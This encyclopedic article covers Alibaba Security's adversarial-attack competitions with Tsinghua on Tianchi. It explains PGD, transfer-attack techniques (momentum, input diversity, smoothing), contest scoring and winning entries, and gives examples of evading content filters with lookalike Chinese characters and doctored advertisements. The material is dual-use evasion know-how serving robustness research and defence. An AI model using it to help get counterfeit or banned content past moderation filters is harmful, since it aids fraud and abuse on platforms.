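# Alibaba Security's adversarial-attack competitions on the Tianchi platform

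## What adversarial examples are and why an online marketplace cares about them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. From 2019, Alibaba Security, the central security department of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba Group, ran public competitions on such inputs, usually with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The competitions took place on Tianchi, Alibaba Cloud's platform for data and machine-learning contests, and the numbered ones form the Security AI Challenger series. Contestants tried to fool image classifiers, object detectors, face recognition systems and content filters. In later rounds they also tried to make models harder to fool.

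The rules and scoring of these contests use a few ideas that academic researchers developed between 2013 and 2017. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier choose a wrong label, and they found one that was hard to see for every network they studied and every image they tried.

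### How tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, one of the simplest image models. Suppose such a classifier decides whether a product photograph shows a certain logo. The photograph has 10,000 grey pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the products and answers "logo" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and that this photograph scores +2, well above zero.

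Now a seller darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 2/255 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Ordinary digital images store 256 levels of brightness, so each pixel shifts by two levels, which nobody will notice. Each change lowers the score by about 0.0004, so all 10,000 together lower it by about 3.9, to −1.9, and the classifier outputs "no logo". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.04.

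Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If an attacker can change each of n pixels by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the score can change by ε × m × n, so it can change more in an image with more pixels even if ε stays the same. They tried this attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The pixel changes were large, a quarter of the full brightness range, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

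Modern image models are deep neural networks, which are not linear overall, and researchers disagree about whether the same arithmetic explains their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because such networks behave almost linearly around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict this. The networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The attacks work either way, but the logo example is a more reliable guide to how small changes can add up than to what happens inside a deep network.

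### Measuring a change

The size of a change can be measured as the distance between the original input x and the altered input x̃, written ‖x − x̃‖. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes adversarial examples as inputs for which this distance is very small but the network's output is wrong. Contest organisers limit the distance with a perturbation budget, the largest change their rules allow.

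The l-infinity measure (l∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an l∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may alter every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The l0 measure counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much. It suits sticker-like attacks, which can change a few pixels to any colour. The doctored product photograph has a small l∞ distance of 2/255 but an l0 distance of 10,000, because every pixel changed.

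Neither number matches human perception well, but researchers like such measures because their definitions are simple and clear, according to *A Brief Introduction to Visual Adversarial Samples* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Pixel measures make no sense for text, since one character cannot differ from another by 8/255. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), who built a defence for Chinese text filters at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, counted altered words instead in *TextShield*.

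### What the attacker knows

A budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, may change and wants. Some attackers want any wrong answer (a non-targeted attack) and others want a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge affects how the attack works more than the goal does, and three terms help explain why. Logits are the raw scores, one for each class, that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply.

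A white-box attack can use the target model's gradients, which outsiders seldom have. A seller on a shopping site can learn little more than whether an uploaded photograph stays up. A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals. The attacker can query the target repeatedly and estimate from its answers which changes help, or use the gradients of a surrogate model to attack it and hope the result also fools the target. When an attack on the surrogate also fools the target, researchers call this transfer.

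Adversarial examples built to fool one model sometimes fool others, but not reliably. Szegedy and colleagues built them on one model that classifies handwritten digits and tested them on others. Examples built on one linear classifier made a network with two hidden layers err 48.1% of the time, while random noise about twice as strong made it err only 5% of the time. Examples built on that network fooled a slightly larger one only 6.6% of the time, but their changes were less than half the size of those in the linear classifier's examples.

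Wang and colleagues ran a small test that suggests how much harder an attack is without knowledge of the model. They took two face photographs and looked for the smallest l∞ change that would make a face recognition model accept one person as the other. Attacks that used the model's gradients needed a change of 0.022 to 0.024 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 6/255. Query attacks needed 0.020 and 0.031, but they required many queries, which a system's operator may well notice. Attacks transferred from another model needed between 0.16 (about 41 brightness levels) and 0.35, and the simplest transfer method failed outright. The test covered only one pair of faces, so its results may not generalize, but a gap of this kind is why contestants put so much work into methods that improve transfer.

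### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its forerunner is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack of the field. The update is

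xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. In order:

1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Compute ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move each pixel by the step size α in that direction.
4. Apply the projection Π, which resets any pixel that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.
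5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Take a pixel whose original value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 107, then tries 109, and the projection puts it at 108. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign. (The word "descent" is confusing, since the attack climbs. Formally it descends on the negative of the loss.)

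A restart runs the whole attack again from a new starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on individual images, found that the final loss values clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Still, the accuracy of their hardened digit classifier fell from 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps to 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore depends on the strength of the attack, and a better attack can only lower it. The corresponding measure for the attacker is the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the target model gets wrong.

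### Adversarial training

PGD is also the engine of the standard defence. In adversarial training the developer trains the model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, S is the set of all changes within the budget, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the change that does the most damage. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of setting the parameters to keep the loss low in those worst cases. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the model on the altered batch. This defence fails if the inner attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at large budgets, the network adapted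 to the narrow set of examples it produced and had no resistance to PGD.

They tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their large network reached 95.2% accuracy. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Losing eight points of ordinary accuracy is a serious drawback for a company whose filters mostly handle honest listings. The adversarially trained network's accuracy also depended on the attacker's access to it. It was 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack, but 86.0% on seven-step examples transferred from an ordinarily trained copy.

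### What an attacker gains on a shopping platform

A seller of counterfeit handbags needs buyers to see the logo and the platform's logo detector to miss it. Similarly, people who advertise banned goods or post abuse need their message to get past a filter and still reach a human audience. This is more or less the definition of an adversarial example, with money at stake. A face check is different because the attacker only needs to fool the model into accepting one person as another.

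In announcing a contest on product photographs, Alibaba (2019) called deep-learning systems a "lucrative target" for attackers. It did not say who would profit, but the organisers' jobs suggest an answer. Yuan He worked on automated content moderation in the company's security department. Hui Xue, who had a background in fraud risk, led a team of more than 50 engineers and scientists who built AI for that department.

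Alibaba had been working on logos for years by then. *LOGO-Net* (Hoi, Wu and colleagues, 2015), which Xue co-wrote, introduced a database of logos in product images and named intellectual property protection as a use for it. Xue and He were also among the Alibaba staff who wrote *The Open Brands Dataset* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2020), for which they gathered more than 1.4 million branded images from search engines and from shopping sites including Alibaba's Taobao, Tmall and AliExpress. They wrote that brand recognition protects business owners from unfair competition. The average logo in their collection filled 1.2% of the picture, so a seller who wanted to hide one would have only a small area to alter. They also warned that brands closely resembling luxury ones raise a network's error rate, which means a seller could evade the detector with a lookalike logo, without using gradients.

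Counterfeiters could plausibly use adversarial examples against logo detectors, but it is less clear whether they do. Jia and Wei (2021), whose entry took second place in Alibaba's logo contest, claim in *An Effective and Robust Detector for Logo Detection* that some attackers do, but their abstract names no incident.

Evasion of text filters is well documented. Li and colleagues collected 4,000 abusive or pornographic posts from Chinese social media in which the writers had disguised at least one word. A typical trick is to swap characters for lookalikes, so that 赌博 (gambling) becomes the meaningless 堵搏, which a Chinese reader still understands. Undefended classifiers that scored between 86% and 90% on ordinary test data fell below 50% on these posts. The posts did not come from product listings, but Li and colleagues were already building their defence into GreenNet, Alibaba's moderation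 service.

The best evidence on banned images comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019). Among about 4.04 million images from the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, the researchers found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements doctored to evade filters. They counted an image only if at least one of four widely used detectors missed it, and 35.6% of those counted got past all four. The advertisers had visibly altered the images with blur, noise, added texture and conversion to grey. Yuan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found evidence of real-life attacks using the nearly invisible perturbations that academics study.

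That finding is hard to reconcile with contests that set tight budgets. A limit of 8/255 keeps a change close to invisible, but people who evade filters for a living don't care whether a change is visible as long as the picture still sells. The limit is still useful as a minimum test, since a model that fails under a small budget also fails under any larger one. But passing that test is little evidence that a model can handle a blurred photograph with a phone number across it.

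Other attacks are known mainly from researchers' demonstrations. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) describes four black-box attacks and a test of the image detectors on five commercial cloud platforms, including Alibaba Cloud. Dong's Tsinghua doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), includes an attack on a commercial face recognition system. A criminal would usually face another obstacle, because a face check takes its own picture. Wang and colleagues note that changes to physical objects must be larger to survive being photographed, and are easier to spot. Cao, Zhu and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese company Ping An Technology, still found the real threat level of such attacks hard to assess in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024).

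Platforms can also use adversarial examples against attackers. *Text Captcha Is Dead* (2020) presents a system that adds adversarial perturbations to captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so that automated solvers misread them. The developers deployed it on an online platform with nearly a billion users.

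## How the competitions were organised, round by round

The first contest was the IJCAI-19 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge, named after the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met in Macao in August 2019. It had three tracks. In two of them, contestants attacked classifiers of product photographs. One of these was non-targeted, and the other was targeted, meaning that contestants had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, which was picked at random. In the third track, defence, contestants built classifiers meant to withstand altered photographs. Alibaba planned to release 110,000 product images in 110 categories, and wrote that no earlier competition had used images from online shopping.

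All three organisers worked for Alibaba. Hui Xue led the security department's AI team. Yuan He specialised in content moderation; he had earned his degrees at Tsinghua and managed research on document analysis at Fujitsu. Yiting Wang ran Tianchi, which had already hosted more than 100 competitions, including one for IJCAI in each of the previous four years. The organisers gave tentative dates of 15 February to 31 May 2018, evidently a mistake for 2019.

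### Scoring the 2019 challenge

The attack tracks charged contestants for every change they made, and the lowest score won. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, give the formula for one image and one target model:

D = (1/d²) · Σᵢⱼ ‖xᵢⱼ − x̃ᵢⱼ‖₂ if the attack succeeds, and D = 64 if it fails

The image is d × d pixels, and xᵢⱼ is the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. D is therefore the average distance between a pixel's old colour and its new one. The final score was the average of D over all images and target models.

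Attackers score better under this measure if they concentrate their changes in fewer pixels. Shifting three colour values by 4 levels each adds 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 to the sum if the values are in three different pixels, but only √(16 + 16 + 16), or about 6.9, if they are in the same pixel.

Wu and colleagues, a team from Purdue University in the United States, won the targeted track. Their program had to process 550 images in 25 minutes, less than three seconds each, so they started with small, cheap changes and allowed larger ones only where those failed:

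1. Attack a surrogate model they had trained themselves, changing only a central block of the picture.
2. Continue from the result against two official models, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. At each step, follow the average gradient of whichever models still resist, and take smaller steps as the target label becomes more probable.
3. If either model still resists, try again with larger steps and the whole picture open to change.

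The team scored 41.64 with ordinary PGD on the two official models. Switching to TensorFlow, which the organisers used to run their target models, lowered the score to 41.00. The new algorithm lowered it to 39.82, and a set of practical tricks lowered it to 38.62. Adding the third model then gave the largest gain, lowering the score to 34.98. The order of these changes may have affected the size of each gain, but the choice of surrogates seems to have mattered more than the refinements to PGD.

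A score of 34.98 is hard to interpret because different combinations of failures and pixel changes could produce it. If half of the attacks had failed, the failures would have contributed 32 points, and the successful attacks would have changed each pixel by about 6 levels on average. The score would be the same if only a fifth had failed and the successful attacks had changed each pixel by about 28 levels. Wu and colleagues report that two of the three models given to contestants were also used for scoring, so the contest was only partly black-box. Their code came only 23rd in the non-targeted track.

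In the defence track, a model scored zero for each image it misclassified. For each image it classified correctly, it scored the average size of the change the attack had made. The organisers averaged these scores over 550 test images and several black-box attacks. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (Zhang, Jung and Liang, 2019) describes the entry that came fifth. A Fourier transform splits a picture into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). The team found that most of the energy in product photographs lay in the coarse patterns, while the energy of adversarial noise was spread almost evenly. They therefore deleted the finest patterns before the picture reached the classifier.

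Zhang and colleagues' undefended model scored 2.04. Adversarial training raised this to 9.99, the filter alone to 14.97, and the two together to 19.05. Combining several models with different filters gave 19.75, against 20.13 for the winner. The simple filter could beat adversarial training because these attackers had no access to the model and so could not aim their noise at what the filter let through. A white-box attacker could have done so by computing gradients through the filter, which is differentiable. Zhang and colleagues also counted only about 11,000 training images, a tenth of the number Alibaba had planned. Either Alibaba released fewer than it intended or one of the figures is wrong.

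BestHub's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI* reports that more than 1,000 teams registered and that the winners were to speak at a workshop on AI for business security. IJCAI (2019) scheduled that workshop for 10 August, and the challenge had its own session on the afternoon of 15 August.

### The numbered rounds

Four later contests are well documented. The fourth round of the Security AI Challenger series accompanied CIKM 2020, a conference on information and knowledge management. Contestants tried to stop object detectors from finding anything in a photograph. *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020) describes the winning entry.

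The sixth round accompanied CVPR 2021, a large computer vision conference, and had two tracks. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the white-box track, where the targets were classifiers hardened by adversarial training. The other track used ImageNet, a standard photo collection with 1,000 classes, and was "unrestricted", meaning contestants could make large, visible changes to an image as long as people still recognised the object. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes this track, and *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) presents the winning method.

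In the seventh round, at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2021, contestants had to build a logo detector that would still work on doctored images. Jia and Wei call this round "Phase 7". A further round accompanied the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in early 2022. The organisers specified the classifiers, so contestants could improve robustness mainly by changing the training data. *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the entry that finished fourth, and *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the one that finished eighth. Neither team numbers the round, but it was probably the eighth, since it came after the seventh.

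That leaves the first, second, third and fifth rounds, and four subjects: face recognition, ImageNet classifiers, abusive-text filters and forgery detectors. It is uncertain which round covered which subject. The ImageNet contest was probably an early one. Equation and LayneH published their third-place code as *Attack-ImageNet*, and it uses models from a method that appeared in November 2019 and software versions typical of that year.

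The dates below are those of the conferences, and the contests themselves ran earlier.

| Round | Conference and date | Task | Target system | Academic partner | Participation | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnumbered | IJCAI, August 2019 | Attack and defence | Product-image classifiers | None named | Over 1,000 teams | BestHub |
| First, second, third and fifth | Uncertain | Attack | Face recognition, ImageNet classifiers, abusive-text filters and forgery detectors, in uncertain order | Uncertain | Uncertain | None |
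| Fourth | CIKM, October 2020 | Attack | Object detectors | Tsinghua | 1,701 teams | Liu and colleagues |
| Sixth, white-box track | CVPR, June 2021 | Attack | Adversarially trained classifiers | Tsinghua | Over 1,600 teams | Dong and colleagues |
| Sixth, unrestricted track | CVPR, June 2021 | Attack | ImageNet classifiers | Tsinghua | 1,559 teams | *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* |
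| Seventh | ACM Multimedia, October 2021 | Defence | Logo detectors | None named | 36,489 teams | Jia and Wei |
| Probably eighth | AAAI, early 2022 | Defence | CIFAR-10 classifiers | Tsinghua | 3,691 teams | Zhong and colleagues |

It is unclear whether the series continued after early 2022. Tianchi later took registrations for a contest with a similar theme, the Global AI Defense Challenge, but it had different organisers. According to PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024), they were two industry and academic bodies and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. One track dealt with image generators and the other with forged financial certificates. The timetable for the next edition had the leading entrants submit code for expert review (Business Wire, 2025).

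Chen and colleagues write that the ten best teams in the unrestricted track won prizes, but the amounts are undocumented, as they are for the other rounds of the Alibaba series.

### From open leaderboard to hidden test

Each time contestants upload altered images to a public leaderboard and get a score back, they learn something about the target models, much as a query attacker does. With enough patience, they can end up with an attack that fits only those models. The organisers usually dealt with this by opening with a public stage and then changing the targets.

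The white-box track had three rounds, and contestants submitted source code in all of them. In the first, they attacked 15 hardened models whose identities they knew, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. The best 100 teams advanced to the second round, which used the same images but 15 secret models. Dong and colleagues explain that they kept these models secret so that nobody could tailor an attack to them. The best 20 teams then chose two submissions each for a final run on 10,000 images from each dataset. The final added images but no new models, so it made the ranking more precise but didn't test whether the attacks would work on other defences.

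In the unrestricted track, the organisers released 5,000 images for the first stage. For the second, they released another 5,000 and replaced the three target models with larger ones. The second stage lasted only seven days, so contestants had little time to learn how the new models behaved. The ten highest scorers reached the final automatically. A committee reviewed anonymised entries and chose ten more from the teams ranked 11th to 30th or 11th to 50th (Chen and colleagues give both ranges). Finalists submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on 5,000 private images.

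Five markers then compared each altered image with its original, voting on whether the meaning had changed and grading the picture's quality. People did this because no formula reliably measures whether a heavily altered picture still looks right. Their judgments changed the ranking greatly. The team GoodAdv had fooled the first-stage models with only 46% of its images, but it finished second because most of its pictures looked good. The team Advers, which had fooled them with 95%, finished fourth.

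The other rounds followed the pattern more loosely. The 2019 challenge had a preliminary stage and a final, but two of the official models counted towards the score. The AAAI round had two stages, each with its own private test set and pair of classifiers. In the CIKM round, the organisers added up scores from four detectors, and the winners needed direct access to only two of them.

### Who supplied what

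Tsinghua's side of the partnership consisted of the TSAIL machine-learning laboratory and RealAI, a company that grew out of it. Two Tsinghua organisers, Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu, listed RealAI as a second affiliation in the reports on both CVPR tracks. Contestants also saw the contests as a joint project. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), which presents an attack entered in the white-box track, credits Alibaba and Tsinghua with launching that track, and Zhong and colleagues credit both with launching the whole programme.

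Tianchi hosted every round, and Alibaba presumably paid for the prizes, while Tsinghua contributed attack software and defences. Only the 2019 challenge and the logo round used product images, the kind of data Alibaba itself handles. The object-detection round, both CVPR tracks and the AAAI round used public datasets that were already common in academic research. This made the results easier to compare with published work, but the images were less like those Alibaba's filters had to handle.

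In the white-box track, contestants wrote their attacks to fit ARES, Tsinghua's open-source library for testing robustness. Most of the hardened models came from research groups elsewhere, but papers led by Dong or his Tsinghua colleague Tianyu Pang supplied 3 of the 15 known models and 7 of the 15 secret ones used in the deciding stage. Five of those seven came from a single paper. Contestants whose attacks happened to suit that group's way of training models therefore had an advantage.

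The unrestricted track needed no special defences because its targets were ordinary image classifiers whose inputs were lightly blurred and padded. Xiao Yang and Wenzhao Xiang, two members of the track's runner-up team, GoodAdv, are also listed alongside the organisers in the reports on both CVPR tracks. Their role in running the contests is unclear. The overlap is not evidence of unfair treatment, but it is a reason to check the organisers' conflict-of-interest rules, if there were any.

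### How many teams really competed

Registration numbers make the contests look much larger than they were. The clearest example is the unrestricted track, which has separate counts for teams that signed up and teams that competed. The winners placed first "out of 1,559 teams", but Chen and colleagues, who ran the contest, received 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams. So roughly 6% of the teams submitted anything, averaging about 30 submissions each.

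The white-box track had more than 1,600 teams but only a little over 2,500 submissions, fewer than two per team. The contest had more than one stage, so some teams must have submitted several times, and many others probably submitted once or not at all. Dong and colleagues counted about 100 high-quality attacks. Under the rules, 100 teams advanced to the second stage, so the figure may not reflect a separate judgement of quality.

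The logo round's count of 36,489 teams is the hardest to explain. It is about ten times that of the next largest round, and there is no matching count of submissions. If 6% of the teams had competed, as in the unrestricted track, more than 2,000 would have trained a logo detector on a dataset of 584,920 images, which seems unlikely. Finishing second was still a good result, but mainly because it meant beating the few serious entries.

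Some people entered more than once. Ye Liu's team, green hand, won the object-detection round in 2020 and the white-box track in 2021, though Liu had different teammates each time. Huanqian Yan of Beihang University was on a top-five team in the unrestricted track and on the runner-up team in the logo round. Most of the leading entrants worked at Chinese universities, and one top-five team in the unrestricted track came from the Chinese military's Army Engineering University. Foreign entrants included Purdue's winning team in 2019 and a researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, who was on the team that won the unrestricted track.

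## Attacks on image classifiers that contestants could not see

In the ImageNet contests, contestants had to fool classifiers that they could neither run nor inspect. The organisers returned only a score. The team Advers didn't know what image size the hidden models used, as yufengzhe1 (2021) explains in *Attack classification models with transferability*, the notes to the team's code. The leading teams therefore used publicly available classifiers as surrogates and relied on their attacks transferring to the hidden models.

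A team usually attacks several surrogates at once by running a picture through all of them, averaging their logits, and following the gradient of that average. A picture that fools five networks probably exploits something they have in common, and a sixth network may well share it. The choice of surrogates matters too. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* reports that adversarial examples transfer well between networks of similar design. They also transfer more easily from vision transformers, which treat a picture as a sequence of patches, to the older convolutional networks than in the other direction.

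### Keeping an attack from overfitting

The main obstacle is overfitting. An attack like PGD keeps adjusting a picture until the surrogate fails, and some of those adjustments exploit peculiarities that no other network has. Wang, Yan and colleagues, who were all members of Advers or worked with it at Beihang University, measured the effect in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (2021). At least 99.9% of the pictures they made to attack one network, ResNet-101, fooled it, but the same pictures fooled three other networks only 57% to 82% of the time, depending on the technique.

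Most of the leading teams used some mix of three techniques against overfitting: momentum, input diversity and translation-invariant smoothing. Together they give this update:

g = W ∗ ∇ₓL( f(T(xₜ, p)), y )

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + g / ‖g‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁) )

Here f is the surrogate, or the average of several. The last line is the PGD update with a running total, m, in place of the current gradient. The total starts at zero.

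The second line adds momentum. At each step, the total keeps a share μ of its old value and adds the new gradient. With μ = 0.8, a gradient from five steps ago still has about a third of its original weight (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Dividing by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g, keeps one very steep step from dominating the total. Directions that recur across steps accumulate, while those caused by small bumps in the loss tend to cancel out. Small bumps are more likely than broad slopes to be specific to the surrogate, so reducing their influence makes the attack less dependent on that particular model.

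Input diversity is the function T. With probability p, it randomly resizes the picture and pads the edges before the surrogate processes it. Advers's code does this 70% of the time, enlarging the picture by up to 15%. Because the picture's position shifts slightly at each step, the attack can't depend on particular pixels lining up with particular filters in the surrogate.

In translation-invariant smoothing, the attacker applies a small blurring filter, W, to the gradient (∗ stands for convolution, which slides the filter across the picture). The result is roughly what the attacker would get by averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the picture, but it requires computing only one gradient. If the surrogate recognises a bird mainly by its beak, an attack without smoothing concentrates on the exact pixels that most affect the surrogate's output, and it may not fool a network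 that relies more on the wing. Smoothing spreads the changes out, but it also makes them easier to see, especially with a larger filter.

Wang and colleagues tested the techniques on 5,000 of the contest's photographs with a budget of 16/255. They also added their own technique, gradient refining. Input diversity is random, so some of the gradients it produces are unhelpful. To address this, they transformed the picture 11 times at each step and averaged the gradients. The table shows the average success rate against three networks the attack had no access to.

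| Techniques | One surrogate | Two surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Input diversity and smoothing | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Input diversity, smoothing and momentum | 76.1% | 80.8% |
| All three with gradient refining | 82.1% | 84.3% |

Momentum made the largest difference. A second surrogate added almost 10 points to the simplest attack but only about 2 to the strongest, which suggests that the techniques provide some of the same benefit as extra surrogates. These figures are averages over three networks, one of which had undergone adversarial training. Even the best attack from two surrogates fooled that network only 64.8% of the time, against 97.0% for the easiest network.

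People close to the contest developed much of this toolkit. Google Brain had run an earlier contest at the NIPS conference in 2017, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Their co-authors from the top-placing teams include Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu of Tsinghua, who all later organised the 2021 tracks, and Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University, who went on to develop input diversity. Dong was the lead author of both the momentum and the smoothing methods, which many of the 2021 contestants refined.

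There is less agreement on details such as the number of steps. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran most transfer attacks for 10 steps and white-box attacks for 20. In the 2021 track, the team fangzheng00 found that more steps improved transfer, and ran 100. Xu, Lu and Wang (2025) list why adversarial examples transfer among the open research directions in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*. Success rates keep rising. Shu, Tu and Liu (2025) treated the object in a picture differently from its background and raised the success rate by 3.4 and 10.4 percentage points over two earlier attacks.

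These attacks also work on commercial services. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, 2023) reports success rates of 68.7% on Tencent Cloud and 64.8% on Baidu AI Cloud for a method that corrects each step of the attack using gradients from nearby inputs.

### The earlier ImageNet round

Alibaba's first ImageNet contest may have been the second round of the Security AI Challenger series. The best evidence of how contestants approached it is the third-place code by Equation and LayneH. They call their target a "defense model", so it was probably a classifier hardened against attack.

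Their attack was PGD with steps that shrank over time, plus three additions. They balanced pushing the picture away from its correct label with pulling it towards a particular wrong one. They summed the loss over several sizes of the picture and its mirror image, which serves much the same purpose as input diversity. They also averaged the logits of several adversarially trained surrogates.

The last choice probably mattered most, because attacks built on ordinary networks transfer poorly to hardened ones. The surrogates came from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which presents networks with extra blocks that smooth out noise in their internal features. One of them had won the defence track of CAAD, a 2018 contest, where a model got credit for an image only if it classified it correctly against all 48 unknown attackers. Any change that fooled such robust surrogates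 presumably had a fair chance of fooling another hardened model.

One of the two contestants competed again. The account that holds this code belongs to Fangcheng Liu of Peking University and also holds *GA-Attack*, the code of AdvRandom, which won the unrestricted track in 2021.

### The unrestricted track and its machine score

For the 2021 track, the organisers picked 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 15,000 in all, and used a third of them in each stage. They chose only photographs that the target models classified correctly, so every error in the contest came from a contestant's changes.

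The targets in the first stage were three convolutional networks: EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v4. For the second stage, the organisers switched to EfficientNet-L2, ResNeSt-269 and the vision transformer ViT-Large. Advers's success rate dropped from 95% to 80%. The team found the new models more robust and responded by allowing larger changes to the images.

The rules set no perturbation budget. Instead, Chen and colleagues give a formula that multiplies success by two measures of how the pictures looked:

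score = 100 × success rate × naturalness × similarity

Naturalness comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers devised to judge image generators. A network called Inception converts every picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. FID compares the averages of those numbers, and how they vary together, between the original photographs and the altered ones. It is zero if the two collections have the same statistics. The organisers converted it into a factor between 0 and 1:

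naturalness = √(1 − min(FID, 200) / 200)

FID applies to whole collections, so it can't tell whether a particular picture still resembles its original. A contestant could have replaced the photographs with other natural ones that happen to fool classifiers. Chen and colleagues added the similarity factor mainly to prevent this. It uses Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which compares a picture with its own original. Both go through a network called VGG, and LPIPS adds up the differences between their internal features, layer by layer. A low value means that the pictures look alike to the network. The conversion was:

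similarity = √(1 − 2 × (LPIPS − 0.2)), with LPIPS limited to the range 0.2 to 0.7

Any value up to 0.2 therefore cost nothing, and a value of 0.7 or more reduced the whole score to zero.

In the second stage, AdvRandom scored 74.93 with a success rate of 82.76%, and the team GoodAdv scored 57.32 with a success rate of 76.04%. Dividing each score by the success rate gives the product of the naturalness and similarity factors, which was 0.905 for AdvRandom and 0.754 for GoodAdv. If the similarity factor was a perfect 1 for both, those products correspond to FIDs of about 36 and 86. Most of the gap between the teams came from picture quality. GoodAdv would have scored 68.8 with AdvRandom's picture quality, but only 62.4 with AdvRandom's success rate.

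Advers had considered adding patches to the photographs or generating new ones with a neural network, but yufengzhe1 writes that the FID and LPIPS factors in the score penalized such changes too heavily. The team went back to adding faint noise within a limit.

### How AdvRandom chose a budget for each picture

Most transfer attacks use the same perturbation budget for every picture. Some pictures need far less change than others, so a budget large enough for the hardest ones distorts the rest more than necessary. AdvRandom searched for the smallest budget that would work on each picture.

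The difficulty is that the attacker can't check whether a change is large enough, since the target is hidden. AdvRandom borrowed a solution from ordinary machine learning. A developer who wants to know whether a model has overfitted tests it on validation data that played no part in training. AdvRandom treated the surrogates in the same way, with one group for building the attack and another for testing it. In the contest, each group consisted of eight networks. For each photograph the program did the following:

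1. Attack the training group with the combined update above, within a budget of 4 brightness levels.
2. Run the result through the validation group and note the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. If that probability is below 1%, stop and submit the picture.
4. Otherwise, continue from the current result with the next budget on the list: 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64 levels.

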